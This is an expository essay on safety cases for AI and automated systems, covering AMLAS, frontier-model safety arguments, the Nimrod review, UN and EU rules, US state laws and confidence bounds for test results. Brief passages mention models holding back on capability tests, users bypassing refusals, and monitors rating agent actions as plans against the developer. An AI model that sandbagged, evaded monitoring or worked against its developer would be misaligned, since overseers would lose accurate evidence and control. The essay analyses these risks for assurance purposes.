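Two weaknesses remain. First, if the model fails verification, the developers return to an earlier stage, and they can hardly fix the problem without learning something about it. AMLAS sets no limit on how often they can then reuse the same verification data. Second, the team deliberately collects hard cases, so a score on the verification data doesn't predict everyday accuracy. A model that fails on 20 per cent of these cases might fail on 1 per cent of ordinary journeys, or 5 per cent, depending on how common hard cases are.

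Stage 6 can compensate for some errors. Hawkins and colleagues describe a pedestrian detector that is right in 80 per cent of video frames and takes a majority vote over several frames. With five frames and independent errors, the vote would be right about 94 per cent of the time. But errors in neighbouring frames are rarely independent, since a pedestrian in dark clothes is hard to see in all of them. The safety case would therefore need measurements of the improvement on real sequences.

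*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to a pedestrian emergency braking system and reports that the process generates 34 pieces of safety evidence. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the method to systems that learn by trial and error. The stages are harder to separate in these systems, because the reward designers choose in stage 4 affects which situations the system explores and therefore which data it learns from.

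AMLAS covers only the learned component and assumes that the safety requirements for the whole car are correct. A full safety case needs a separate argument that they are.

### Safety cases for frontier models

A pedestrian detector has one job. The most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier models, can be put to almost any use, and the main worry about them is catastrophe, such as help with a biological weapon. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, proposed four kinds of argument that a developer could make about such a system:

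- Inability: it could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- Control: it might be able to, but the safeguards around it would prevent this.
- Trustworthiness: it could, but it reliably behaves as intended.
- Deference: credible AI advisers judge it to be safe.

An inability argument begins with a red team, a group that plays the attacker. The team lists ways an unrestricted model could cause a catastrophe, then designs simpler "proxy tasks" that a model would have to manage before it could do any of them. The developer trains the model specifically on those tasks and shows that it still fails. The developer must also argue that this training would have brought out any hidden ability, that the model will stay incapable while it is in use, and that the red team was about as inventive as real attackers would be. The last point is the hardest, because nobody can list every strategy.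 *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans et al., 2024) presents such an argument for cyberattacks.

An argument from safeguards assumes that some users, and some copies of the model, are doing their best to cause harm. Here the red team attacks the model with its monitoring and access limits in place, and the developer has to show that the attacks fail. Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to argue from inability and later ones to need other arguments, since capable models will eventually pass the proxy tasks. They also acknowledged that methods for supporting those other arguments were immature, and that users had easily bypassed safeguards such as trained refusals.

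Leakage affects the two arguments differently. If the proxy tasks leak into the training data, the model will probably score higher and look more dangerous than it is, which is an error on the safe side. The developer should worry more about a score that is too low, either because the testers failed to bring out an ability or because the model held back. In the safeguards argument, leakage can make the model look safer than it is. If a developer tests refusals on 500 harmful requests that it also used to train the model to refuse, the model may refuse all 500 and still comply with harmful requests that weren't in its training data.

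Direct testing can't establish the top claim. As an example of an objective, Buhl and colleagues use a chance below one in ten million per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Confirming this by observation alone, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about 30 million years without such an event. A developer can only argue for a figure like this indirectly, so the quality of the argument matters a great deal. Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to rely on substitutes instead, such as capability thresholds.

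### Templates and changing models

A safety-case author who starts from scratch can easily leave something out. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims into three types, arguments into five and evidence into seven, and shows how to combine these reusable parts. Earlier templates mostly covered a single area, such as cyberattacks or self-driving cars, and different companies could use "robustness claim" to mean quite different things.

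Their most useful additions concern two situations that seldom arose in older safety cases. One is that there may be no known correct answers to test the system against, as in Lee and colleagues' example of a government system that evaluates bids for contracts. The developer can instead argue that the system is no worse than what it replaces. This argument is reasonable, but it is only as good as the comparison. If nobody measured how well human evaluators did the job, "no worse" might be a very low standard.

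The model may also change after approval, for example when an outside supplier updates it. Lee and colleagues want developers to link claims to live measurements and to revise the case with each update. Locherer and colleagues suggest a similar alarm for a system that detects people. If the system misses a person in, say, five successive frames, engineers should treat the claim as invalid and look for the cause before anyone gets hurt. This alarm requires another way to detect the person, such as a second sensor.

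Templates make safety cases easier to write and compare, but also easier to fill in without thinking.

### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had taken nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, published his findings in 2009. In passages quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it had missed the key dangers. Those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

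They had started from the conclusion. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) described a culture of "paper safety", in which contractors wrote long, obscure documents with too little input from the people who operated the aircraft. A safety case is particularly prone to this because its author sets out to show that the system is safe and usually works for someone who wants that conclusion.

Haddon-Cave recommended the name "risk case" so that authors would start by looking for danger. Clymer and colleagues suggest writing both a safety case and a risk case, with the risk case arguing against the system as if it were on trial. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities including the Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases, and that Haddon-Cave meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. Both points are fair, but neither shows that a written case against the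 system is a bad idea, since it would at least give somebody the job of finding flaws in the safety argument.

Independent review partly serves the same purpose. Buhl and colleagues recommend that one group write the safety case, another review it, and a third decide, and that reviewers repeat some of the tests themselves. Reviewers need the time and skill to do this, and a weak case may still pass because so much depends on judgement.

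*Assurance 2.0* tackles the bias within the document. Authors must look for defeaters and record each one with their answer. Evidence must also discriminate, meaning it should be likely if the claim is true and unlikely if the claim is false. For example, suppose a reviewer thinks a tool is equally likely to be good or bad, and that a good tool has a 90 per cent chance of passing the test. If the test set has leaked, a bad tool might have an 80 per cent chance of passing too, and a pass should raise the reviewer's confidence that the tool is good only from 50 to 53 per cent. If a bad tool had only a 5 per cent chance, as it might on fresh data, a pass should raise that confidence to 95 per cent.

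Authors can also state how confident they are, though there is no agreed way to do it. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a method that counts how many of the known defeaters, or objections, the author has resolved. A careless team that thought of only two objections and answered both would score higher than a careful team that found 20 and answered 18. The count also gives trivial and fatal objections the same weight.

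Some authors attach a probability to each claim instead. This shows how quickly doubts add up. If a top claim needs five sub-claims and the author is 95 per cent sure of each, the chance that all five are true is about 77 per cent if they are independent, and could be as low as 75 per cent if they are not. But these probabilities are usually opinions, and multiplying them can make them look more precise than they are.

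### Objections to frontier safety cases

Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think much of the work on frontier models uses the term "safety case" without following the method. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and testing is only one of many steps. They argue that frontier safety cases tend to start when the model is finished and conclude that it is safe because the developer could not find anything wrong with it. They also criticise the cyberattack template for placing evidence directly under a claim with no argument connecting the two.

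Buhl and colleagues do say, as Feakins and colleagues acknowledge, that developers should begin the safety case during development and update it after release, but they discuss this only briefly. The criticism matters particularly for test data, because a developer that starts its safety case after training can no longer keep test items out of the training data. It can only search the training data for them or collect new ones.

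Feakins and colleagues discuss a more basic objection from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. They reply that a proper safety case consists largely of gathering evidence about risks throughout development. That is true of good safety cases, but the people who wrote the Nimrod's also believed they were writing a safety case.

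### Whether safety cases work

Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer, has questioned whether there is evidence that safety cases work. Sujan et al. (2016) cite her 2011 work, and a study by Rena Steinzor from the same year, for the lack of evidence that safety cases are effective as a regulatory tool. Buhl and colleagues, who favour safety cases, concede that there is still little empirical evidence. Their main support is that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective. This is weak evidence, because people who write safety cases for a living are unlikely to judge them ineffective. No controlled study appears to have shown that safety cases lead to better decisions.

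Such evidence would be hard to get from accident records. Suppose serious accidents happen once in 1,000 plant-years and safety cases halve that rate. A study would need about 47,000 plant-years with safety cases and as many without to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Industries that adopt safety cases tend to change their rules, equipment and management at the same time, so even a clear fall in accidents would be hard to attribute to the safety cases.

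*Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* asks which research methods could produce better evidence. One feasible option would be an experiment in which researchers plant known flaws in a real set of test records, such as patients who appear in both the training and test data. Half the reviewers would receive a structured safety case, and the other half would receive the same material as an ordinary report. Comparing the number of flaws each group found would show whether safety cases help reviewers find flaws, though it would not prove that they prevent accidents.

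## Where regulators require a safety case

Some regulators now require safety cases, and others require something similar, though the evidence that safety cases work is thin. People use the term "safety case" for all of these requirements, even though they differ considerably. A carmaker that wants approval for a self-driving system under the UN's new rules must submit a structured argument that the system is safe enough. A company that signs the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models must justify the risk it is taking in a document called a Model Report. The provider of a high-risk system under the AI Act must compile a file about the system and its tests, but it is debatable whether the file needs an overall argument.

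The difference matters because a file can contain every document on the list and still give no reason to think the test results will hold for new cases.

### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems. The rules cover systems that do all the driving under certain conditions, for example on motorways, even if a person has to take over elsewhere. They exclude lane keeping and other driver assistance.

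Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the two texts share their technical content but differ in legal force. UN Regulation No. 185 is meant for places such as the EU, Japan and South Korea, where an authority approves each type of vehicle before it goes on sale. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a broader group that includes the United States, China and Canada, and it has no effect on carmakers until a country writes it into its own rules. A country that finds it cannot adopt the regulation gives the Forum its reasons in writing, under the procedure described in the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency.

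Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* predicted that it would take effect about a month after the June vote, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026) is dated 30 July and gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will be considered adopted and take effect when that period ends, around 30 January 2027. That fits a UN official's forecast of January 2027 in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. A country can still opt out of applying the regulation from that date.

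### What the carmaker has to show

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the safety case in the global text as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. It consists of claims, arguments and evidence, like safety cases in other industries. The carmaker must show that its system drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human and poses no unreasonable risk.

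The rules contain few fixed pass marks. At the Forum's March session, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the texts rely more on the safety case, monitoring of cars in use, and the safety management system than on strict test methods. *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, includes a report of the session.

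The safety management system is the set of procedures by which a company manages safety, from the first design to the last car on the road. Auditors examine it separately from the safety case. This makes sense because software updates change the product, and a good safety argument for the first version is little evidence that later versions are safe. Sound procedures for testing updates give the authority some reason to trust those later versions.

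The evidence has to come from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the main paragraphs on testing. Under them, the carmaker must explain:

- how it identifies and generates scenarios for normal driving, for critical situations that need prompt action to avoid a crash, and for failures such as a dead sensor
- how it selects scenarios to test, including ones in which the system has to stop driving normally and bring the car to a safer state
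- which methods, metrics and targets it uses to decide that the tests cover enough of the conditions the system is designed for, including the limits of those conditions

The assessor considers the three kinds of testing together, so simulation can cover situations too dangerous to test on a road. But the simulator must meet credibility criteria. For example, if simulated fog has no effect on the car's sensors, successful drives through it are no evidence of how the car would drive in real fog.

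Foretellix, which sells software that measures how much of the range of possible conditions tests cover, overstates the requirements when it tells carmakers that "miles driven is not evidence". None of the paragraphs it quotes rules out mileage, but they do require a reasoned choice of scenarios. A mileage total can't provide that, because a car can drive a million kilometres on dry motorways without ever meeting a cyclist in the rain.

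The Forum also has a guidance document, which explains the rules without adding duties. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed that assessors could judge coverage by the driving environment, the skills the system needs, the types of scenario and the traffic rules, and noted that no single one of these is enough. For scenarios in which the system must fall back to a safer state, the Commission encourages carmakers to justify the number of scenarios they chose, but it dropped an earlier reference to statistical methods for setting sample sizes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Dropping the reference is a pity, because a carmaker can defend almost any number in words. For tests with people, by contrast, the Commission encourages carmakers to show how they calculated the number of participants, and it warns against using only engineers.

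### Coverage without independence

A set of scenarios stops being an independent test once developers use it to tune the system, even if it covers every condition. A carmaker might run its system on 1,000 simulated scenarios, find 50 failures, and adjust the system until it passes all 1,000. The system might still fail 20 of 1,000 new scenarios of the same kinds.

None of the paragraphs that Foretellix quotes requires the carmaker to keep test scenarios from its developers. Under those paragraphs, assessors check the tests for "coverage, consistency, and relevance". An assessor could object that a scenario is not relevant evidence if the engineers tuned the system to pass it, but would be relying on one general word, much as an official would have to rely on "independent" in the AI Act.

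Carmakers need to rerun scenarios that their systems failed. If a car hits something during testing, proposed guidance from SAE, an industry body, would have the carmaker find the cause and, where the system contributed, show that it fixed the problem before approval. The obvious way to show this is to replay the crash. Carmakers can still test on unseen scenarios if they keep one set for finding and fixing faults and another that the developers never see, as AMLAS recommends for learned components.

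Regulation 185 also provides for confirmatory tests by the assessor, which could be a partial substitute. Under the Commission's proposed guidance, the assessor can use the safety case to choose scenarios, run them in simulation, and test the system outside the conditions it is designed for. The carmaker may not have seen those exact scenarios, but a few tests provide little evidence. A system that fails 2 per cent of new scenarios has an 82 per cent chance of passing ten chosen at random, and a 13 per cent chance of passing 100. An assessor who looks for weak points in the safety case will do better than one who picks scenarios at random. But if the assessor uses the carmaker's simulator, any error in it affects both the carmaker's results and the assessor's.

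### Who reviews it

Regulation 185 has a national approval authority review the safety case, while the global text lets each country decide who reviews it. Because countries recognise each other's approvals, approval from one authority can give a carmaker access to many markets, so carmakers have a reason to apply where the review is least demanding. Switzerland's representative asked whether the regulation's competence requirements also apply to authorities that receive an approval from abroad. The British representative replied that they apply only to the authority that grants it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Laboratories do not need formal accreditation, although the Commission's proposed guidance refers to an international standard for them.

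The drafters regard the work as unfinished, and their list of provisions to improve includes the requirements for the safety case. In October 2026 Japan proposed a review of how the rules should treat "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting the camera images to deciding how to drive. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it is hard to see why such a model made a decision or to trace the cause of a crash. The safety case for such a system would have to depend even more on tests, so the tests' independence would matter more. A separate UN group plans to submit a reference document on AI in vehicles in June 2027.

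In the United States, NHTSA is planning voluntary guidance that may include a chapter on safety cases, and the comment period runs until 31 July 2027. China's representative told the drafters in January that her country's rules would build on the global text and add more detail.

### The Model Report for general-purpose models

Some rules require much the same reasoning without using the term "safety case". The EU's approval rules for automated vehicles set criteria for judging whether a manufacturer's "safety concept" deals with the relevant traffic scenarios, hazards and risks. For general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the nearest equivalent is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose Safety and Security chapter comes from Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and colleagues.

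A company that signs the chapter commits to writing a Safety and Security Model Report before it puts such a model on the market. The report begins by describing the model, including how the company trained it and how it is supposed to behave (Measure 7.1).

Measure 7.2 requires the argument, "a detailed justification" for why the systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins the company has allowed. The company must also explain how it decided to go ahead and list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. These conditions are in effect defeaters. A company might argue that its model can't plan a cyberattack on a power grid because it loses track of long tasks. That argument would fail if customers connected the model to software that kept track for it, so the report should list this as a condition.

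Under Measure 7.3, the company must include as evidence all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and describe the tasks, the scoring and its efforts to bring out the model's full abilities. Where possible, it also compares the scores with those of humans. As with test reports under Annex IV, the word "all" should discourage selective reporting. But the company is the first to judge which results are relevant, and might leave out one it considers a failed experiment.

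The report must also contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection stops the company from choosing flattering examples, and reading even a few answers can expose a badly designed task or a scoring program that marks correct answers wrong. But five samples will often miss less common faults. If 10 per cent of the answers have a fault, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one of the five will show it. If 1 per cent have it, the chance is 5 per cent, and a reader would need about 300 samples for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. The AI Office can ask for more samples, which is probably the most useful part of the measure. Samples are still a poor way to find contamination, since an answer that a model has memorised may look just like one it worked out.

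The remaining measures deal with outsiders and with changes:

- Measure 7.4: the company includes any available reports from independent evaluators and security reviewers. If no independent evaluator took part in testing the model, it explains why the Code allowed this.
- Measure 7.5: it describes developments that change the wider risks, such as a new training technique.
- Measure 7.6: it updates the report if something seriously undermines the justification. For its most capable models it also does so at least every six months, with some exceptions.
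- Measure 7.7: it gives the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those that national security laws require.

The AI Office may accept the full report up to 15 business days late if the company is acting in good faith, but the company must send the justification from Measure 7.2 without delay. Companies publish a summary of the report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

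### What the Code says about test data

The Code is more explicit about leakage than the AI Act. Its standard for evaluations, "high scientific and technical rigour", includes internal validity, meaning that results are as scientifically accurate as possible in the test setting and free from methodological errors. One way to demonstrate this, according to the glossary, is "preventing use of test data in training", for example by splitting the data beforehand and honouring canary strings, which are unique markers that test creators put in their files so that developers can find those files and remove them from training data.

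This wording is useful because it names the problem and two practical steps, but it appears after "may be shown by, e.g.", in a list with sample sizes, repeated runs and other good practices. A company could therefore try to demonstrate internal validity in other ways without addressing leakage. That would be a weak defence if the AI Office knew that test items had been in the training data, because the definition still requires results free from methodological errors that could undermine them. But the AI Office might not know, because Measure 7.3 has no line for reporting a search for leaks.

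The Code also prohibits signatories from training their models on the inputs or outputs of tests that independent evaluators run as part of monitoring after release, unless the evaluators expressly agree. This prevents one way that test data can leak into training.

The Code's concept of a "similarly safe or safer model" may also create a problem. A company can skip some duties, including the six-monthly update, if its new model scores no higher than an approved reference model on relevant benchmarks and there is no other sign of greater risk. If leakage raised the reference model's score from 60 to 70 per cent, a new model that scores 68 without leakage would pass the comparison despite being clearly more capable. The Code calls for a margin wide enough to allow for measurement errors, but a company that doesn't know about the leak can't tell how wide that margin should be. The comparison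 is reliable only if someone has also checked the reference model's training data for leaked test items.

### How binding the Code is

Signing is voluntary, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. A company that does not sign must still meet the AI Act's duties for these models and show in some other way that it does.

Signing the Code gives a company a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A signatory that wrote a Model Report with a one-page justification would break its commitment, but to impose a fine, the Commission would have to show a breach of the Act itself. The Act therefore requires a provider of such a model to deal with the risk, but not to write a Model Report.

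### Whether the AI Act's file is a safety case

The Code doesn't apply to a recruitment tool or a medical scanner. For these high-risk systems, the main document is the technical documentation, and Annex IV lists its contents.

| | Safety case under Regulation 185 | Model Report | AI Act technical documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it must establish | The system drives at least as safely as a competent, careful human | The model's systemic risks are acceptable | The system meets the Act's requirements |
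| Argument linking the evidence to that claim | Required | Required, as a "detailed justification" | Not expressly required |
| Who reads it before launch | The approval authority | The AI Office, which does not have to approve it | Often nobody outside the company |
| Keeping test data out of training | Absent from the paragraphs on coverage | An example of good practice | Implied by the definition of testing data |

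One can reasonably argue that the file amounts to a safety case. It must demonstrate that the system complies with the Act, and Article 9 requires the provider to judge the remaining risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. Annex IV also requires a detailed description of the risk management system. A provider can hardly demonstrate that its judgement about risk was sound without giving its reasons. On this view, once it has given them, linked them to the test results and dealt with the known hazards, it has written a safety case that lacks only the name and the diagram.

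The argument against is that Annex IV requires a provider to justify its choice of performance metrics, but not the level of performance. Suppose the recruitment tool is 80 per cent accurate overall and 70 per cent accurate for disabled applicants. The company can complete every entry by reporting both figures, describing its risk procedures and stating that it considers the remaining risk acceptable. In a safety case, it would have to explain why an error rate 50 per cent higher than the overall rate is acceptable for disabled applicants, or else limit the claim to other applicants. A reviewer could then reject the explanation.

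The provider also doesn't have to include defeaters in the file. These are reasons to doubt its own evidence, such as the possibility that applicants in the test set also appear in the training data. It does have to describe foreseeable risks from the system, such as discrimination. For most stand-alone systems, the provider judges its own file before launch and doesn't have to convince an outsider, which lightens the burden of persuasion that a safety case places on its author.

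The second argument better describes the minimum the Act requires. The Act requires a judgement that the risk is acceptable, but a provider can probably satisfy the list in Annex IV without fully arguing for that judgement. A market surveillance authority might still read the word "demonstrate" as calling for the missing reasoning and ask for it, and a provider that had already written a safety case could answer much more easily. Nothing in Annex IV prevents a provider from including one. Most of the evidence has to be in the file anyway, so the extra work would mainly be explaining how it fits together.

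### California and New York

Two American state laws deal with the most capable models, and both focus on what companies must publish. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold.

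Such a company must publish and follow a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, uses outside assessors, and reviews the results when deciding whether to release a model. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and how much outsiders took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of its assessments of the risks from using models internally.

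SB 53 does not require a developer to argue that the risk of a particular model is acceptable. A developer could publish its method and results without explaining why they justified the release. The law also has no rule on keeping test data out of training, but it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If a developer knew it had trained its model on the same requests it later used to test refusals, and still published the refusal rate as evidence of safety, California's attorney general might have a case. A developer that had never checked for overlap would be harder to pursue, which gives developers a reason not to check.

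New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on changes that brought it close to California's law. Large developers will have to publish a similar framework and summaries of their risk assessments.

The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 went further on testing. It would have required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the procedure, but later changes replaced most of that text with wording modelled on California's. If test items had leaked into the training data, repeating the test would have produced the same inflated score. But the records would have had to identify the items, so an investigator could have searched the training data for them.

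## What a safety case must report about test performance

Laws that require test results mostly let developers decide how to present them, and that choice can determine whether a claim looks sound.

An ambulance service wants a tool that listens to emergency calls and flags the life-threatening ones, so that a crew can leave at once. The developer claims that the tool misses at most 2 per cent of these calls. The developer tests it on 1,000 held-out recordings of calls that hospital records confirmed as life-threatening, and it misses 12.

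### Twelve misses in 1,000 calls

The measured miss rate is 1.2 per cent, well below the limit. But another 1,000 calls might easily have produced 8 misses or 17, so the developer has to allow for luck by working out how high the true miss rate could be before such a good result became implausible. If the true rate were 2 per cent, the developer would expect 20 misses, and the chance of 12 or fewer would be about 4 per cent. At a true rate of about 1.9 per cent, that chance would be 5 per cent.

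That second rate is the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound. It is one-sided because nobody minds if the tool turns out better than claimed. For *k* misses in *n* calls, the bound is the value of *p* that solves

Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *pⁱ* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing from *i* = 0 to *i* = *k*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to pick *i* calls out of *n*. The left side is the chance of *k* misses or fewer. In most spreadsheets, the formula BETA.INV(0.95, 13, 988) gives the answer for 12 misses in 1,000.

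The bound is just below 2 per cent, so the claim stands. With 13 misses, the bound would have been slightly above 2 per cent and the claim would have failed. The developer would then have been tempted to re-examine the missed calls and decide that one patient had not been ill enough to count. The rules for excluding calls therefore have to be set before the test.

The confidence level can also determine whether a claim passes. At 99 per cent confidence, the bound for 12 misses is about 2.3 per cent, and the claim fails. Fields differ in the level they accept. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, mentions that the car industry sometimes uses a 50 per cent level for components. A developer that chose its level after seeing the result could often find one at which its claim passed.

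The 95 per cent describes the method, not this particular tool. If many developers tested tools whose true miss rate was exactly 2 per cent, no more than one in twenty would pass. The calculation also assumes that the calls are independent. If 40 of them came from one motorway pile-up, they would provide less information than 40 calls about separate emergencies.

A small test can also fail a good tool. If the true miss rate were 1 per cent, half the limit, the tool would have about a one in five chance of missing more than 12 calls and failing. With 2,000 calls, the developer could allow 29 misses, and the same tool would pass about 98 per cent of the time. But if one emergency call in 20 is life-threatening, finding another 1,000 life-threatening calls means reviewing about 20,000 more recordings.

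### A small subgroup

Of the 1,000 calls, 100 went through an interpreter, and the tool missed two of those. Two in 100 is exactly the 2 per cent limit, but the upper bound on the miss rate is about 6 per cent, so the claim does not hold for interpreted calls.

This does not show that the tool is worse at interpreted calls. Even if its true miss rate were 1.2 per cent for every kind of call, it would miss two or more in a sample of 100 about a third of the time. The test was too small to support the claim for this group whatever the result, because even with no misses in 100 calls, the upper bound would be 3 per cent. The developer would need at least 149 interpreted calls with no misses, and far more if the tool missed a few.

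One solution is to narrow the claim to calls without an interpreter. The tool missed 10 of the 900 such calls, which gives an upper bound on the miss rate of about 1.9 per cent. The developer can claim a miss rate of at most 2 per cent for these calls, and the ambulance service can send interpreted calls straight to a person until there is more evidence.

The developer should choose the groups in advance. Suppose it divides the calls into ten groups of 100 and the tool is equally good at all of them, with a true miss rate of 1.2 per cent. There is about a 28 per cent chance that at least one group will have four or more misses. Someone who searches enough groups will find one with a poor result, and a developer who may drop groups after seeing the results can leave that one out.

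### Two hundred copied calls

Suppose an auditor finds that 200 of the 1,000 test calls are copies of training calls. The tool missed none of the 200. They may have been easy, or the tool may have memorised them, but either way they are not evidence about new calls. Excluding them leaves 12 misses in 800 calls, a miss rate of 1.5 per cent with an upper bound of about 2.4 per cent, so the main claim fails.

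The measured rate rose by only 0.3 points and is still under the 2 per cent limit, so a report that gave only the percentage would have seemed acceptable both before and after the discovery. The tool may in fact meet the limit, but the developer can no longer claim this on the evidence it has. A test of 800 calls would support that claim only if the tool missed nine or fewer.

Because the original margin was so thin, removing far fewer copies would still have taken the bound above 2 per cent. About 35 calls that the tool got right would have been enough. Whether leakage matters depends on the size of the margin. Most people would probably ignore an overlap of 3.5 per cent, which would be reasonable in a test with a wide margin.

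### The rule of three

When a test produces no failures at all, the upper bound is easy to work out by hand. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The bound is the rate at which that chance is 5 per cent:

1. (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
2. Taking natural logarithms, *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.
3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*.
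4. So *n* × *p* is about 3, and *p* is about 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, if a system has no failures in n independent trials, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. No failures in 300 trials therefore supports a claim that the failure rate is at most about 1 per cent, and no failures in 3,000 supports a claim of at most about 0.1 per cent.

The same shortcut works when there have been some failures, with a larger number in place of the three:

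| Failures | Divide this number by the number of trials |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 10.5 |
| 12 | 19.4 |

This gives 1.94 per cent for 12 misses in 1,000 calls and 6.3 per cent for two in 100, where the exact figure is slightly lower, at 6.2 per cent.

The rule of three is a good check on impressive-sounding results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, describes a simulation in which the model continued 54,218 real coding tasks from inside the company. A monitoring program rated any bad behaviour from 0 to 4, where 4 meant the behaviour was part of a broader plan against the developer's intentions. It gave no 4s. By the rule of three, the true rate of 4s could be as high as one in 18,000 tasks. If customers ran a million similar tasks a day, there could be about 55 such ratings a day. This bound covers only behaviour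 the monitor would catch, in tasks like those in the simulation.

### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars are at least that safe, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles (three divided by the death rate) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

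That is the best case, in which the cars have no fatal accidents. If they do have some, and are 20 per cent safer than human drivers, the company would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating the improvement, which would take the same fleet roughly 500 years. For a 5 per cent improvement, it would need 215 billion miles.

Harm that happens more often is much easier to measure:

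| What the company wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if there are no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate 20 per cent lower, with an 80 per cent chance of success | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

*Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, had covered 271 million miles without a driver by September 2026. Even if nobody had died, that distance would be slightly too short to pass Kalra and Paddock's easiest test for deaths.

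The same miles provide strong evidence about injuries. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports Waymo's claim that its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 per cent. Those figures imply about 185 such crashes for Waymo and 1,026 for human drivers, a difference too large to be due to chance. The comparison's weak point is that the human figure is an estimate. An independent study of about 50 million miles, covered by TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

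None of this was available before Waymo put driverless cars on the road. Before a product goes on sale, its safety case can rarely show by testing that a very rare harm is rare enough. To claim that its tool misses at most one life-threatening call in 100,000, the triage developer would need to test it on 300,000 such calls without a miss.

The developer can instead split the claim into parts that it can test. Suppose a nurse reviews every call that the tool does not flag, and misses 1 in 100 of the life-threatening ones. If the tool misses 2 per cent, the two together would miss 1 in 5,000. But this assumes that the nurse is no more likely to miss the calls that the tool missed, and both may well miss a patient who plays down a heart attack. This approach avoids an impractical test, but the developer has to defend the assumption. It is often the best option, as long as the developer states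 the assumption in the safety case. For self-driving cars, Kalra and Paddock similarly recommend simulation, pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in, and they expect uncertainty to remain anyway.

### What the report should contain

For each way the triage claim failed or nearly failed, the table lists the information that readers need and the developer would report. The last column refers to the EU AI Act, which would treat this tool as high-risk because Annex III lists systems that classify emergency calls.

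| Item | Entry for the triage tool | Legal duty or good practice |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Version 3.2, with its settings and its cut-off for a flag | Duty to state the version; exact test settings are good practice |
| Origin of the test set | Two control rooms, January to June 2026; hospital records supplied the labels | Duty |
| Fingerprint of the test set | A code computed from the file, which changes if anyone alters the file | Good practice |
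| Evidence of separation | How the developer searched for copies, what it found, and who had access | Good practice, though the word "independent" implies some of it |
| Thresholds fixed in advance | At most 2 per cent missed, at 95 per cent confidence | Duty to define metrics and thresholds first; a dated plan is good practice |
| Uncertainty | 12 of 1,000 missed; upper bound 1.9 per cent | Good practice |
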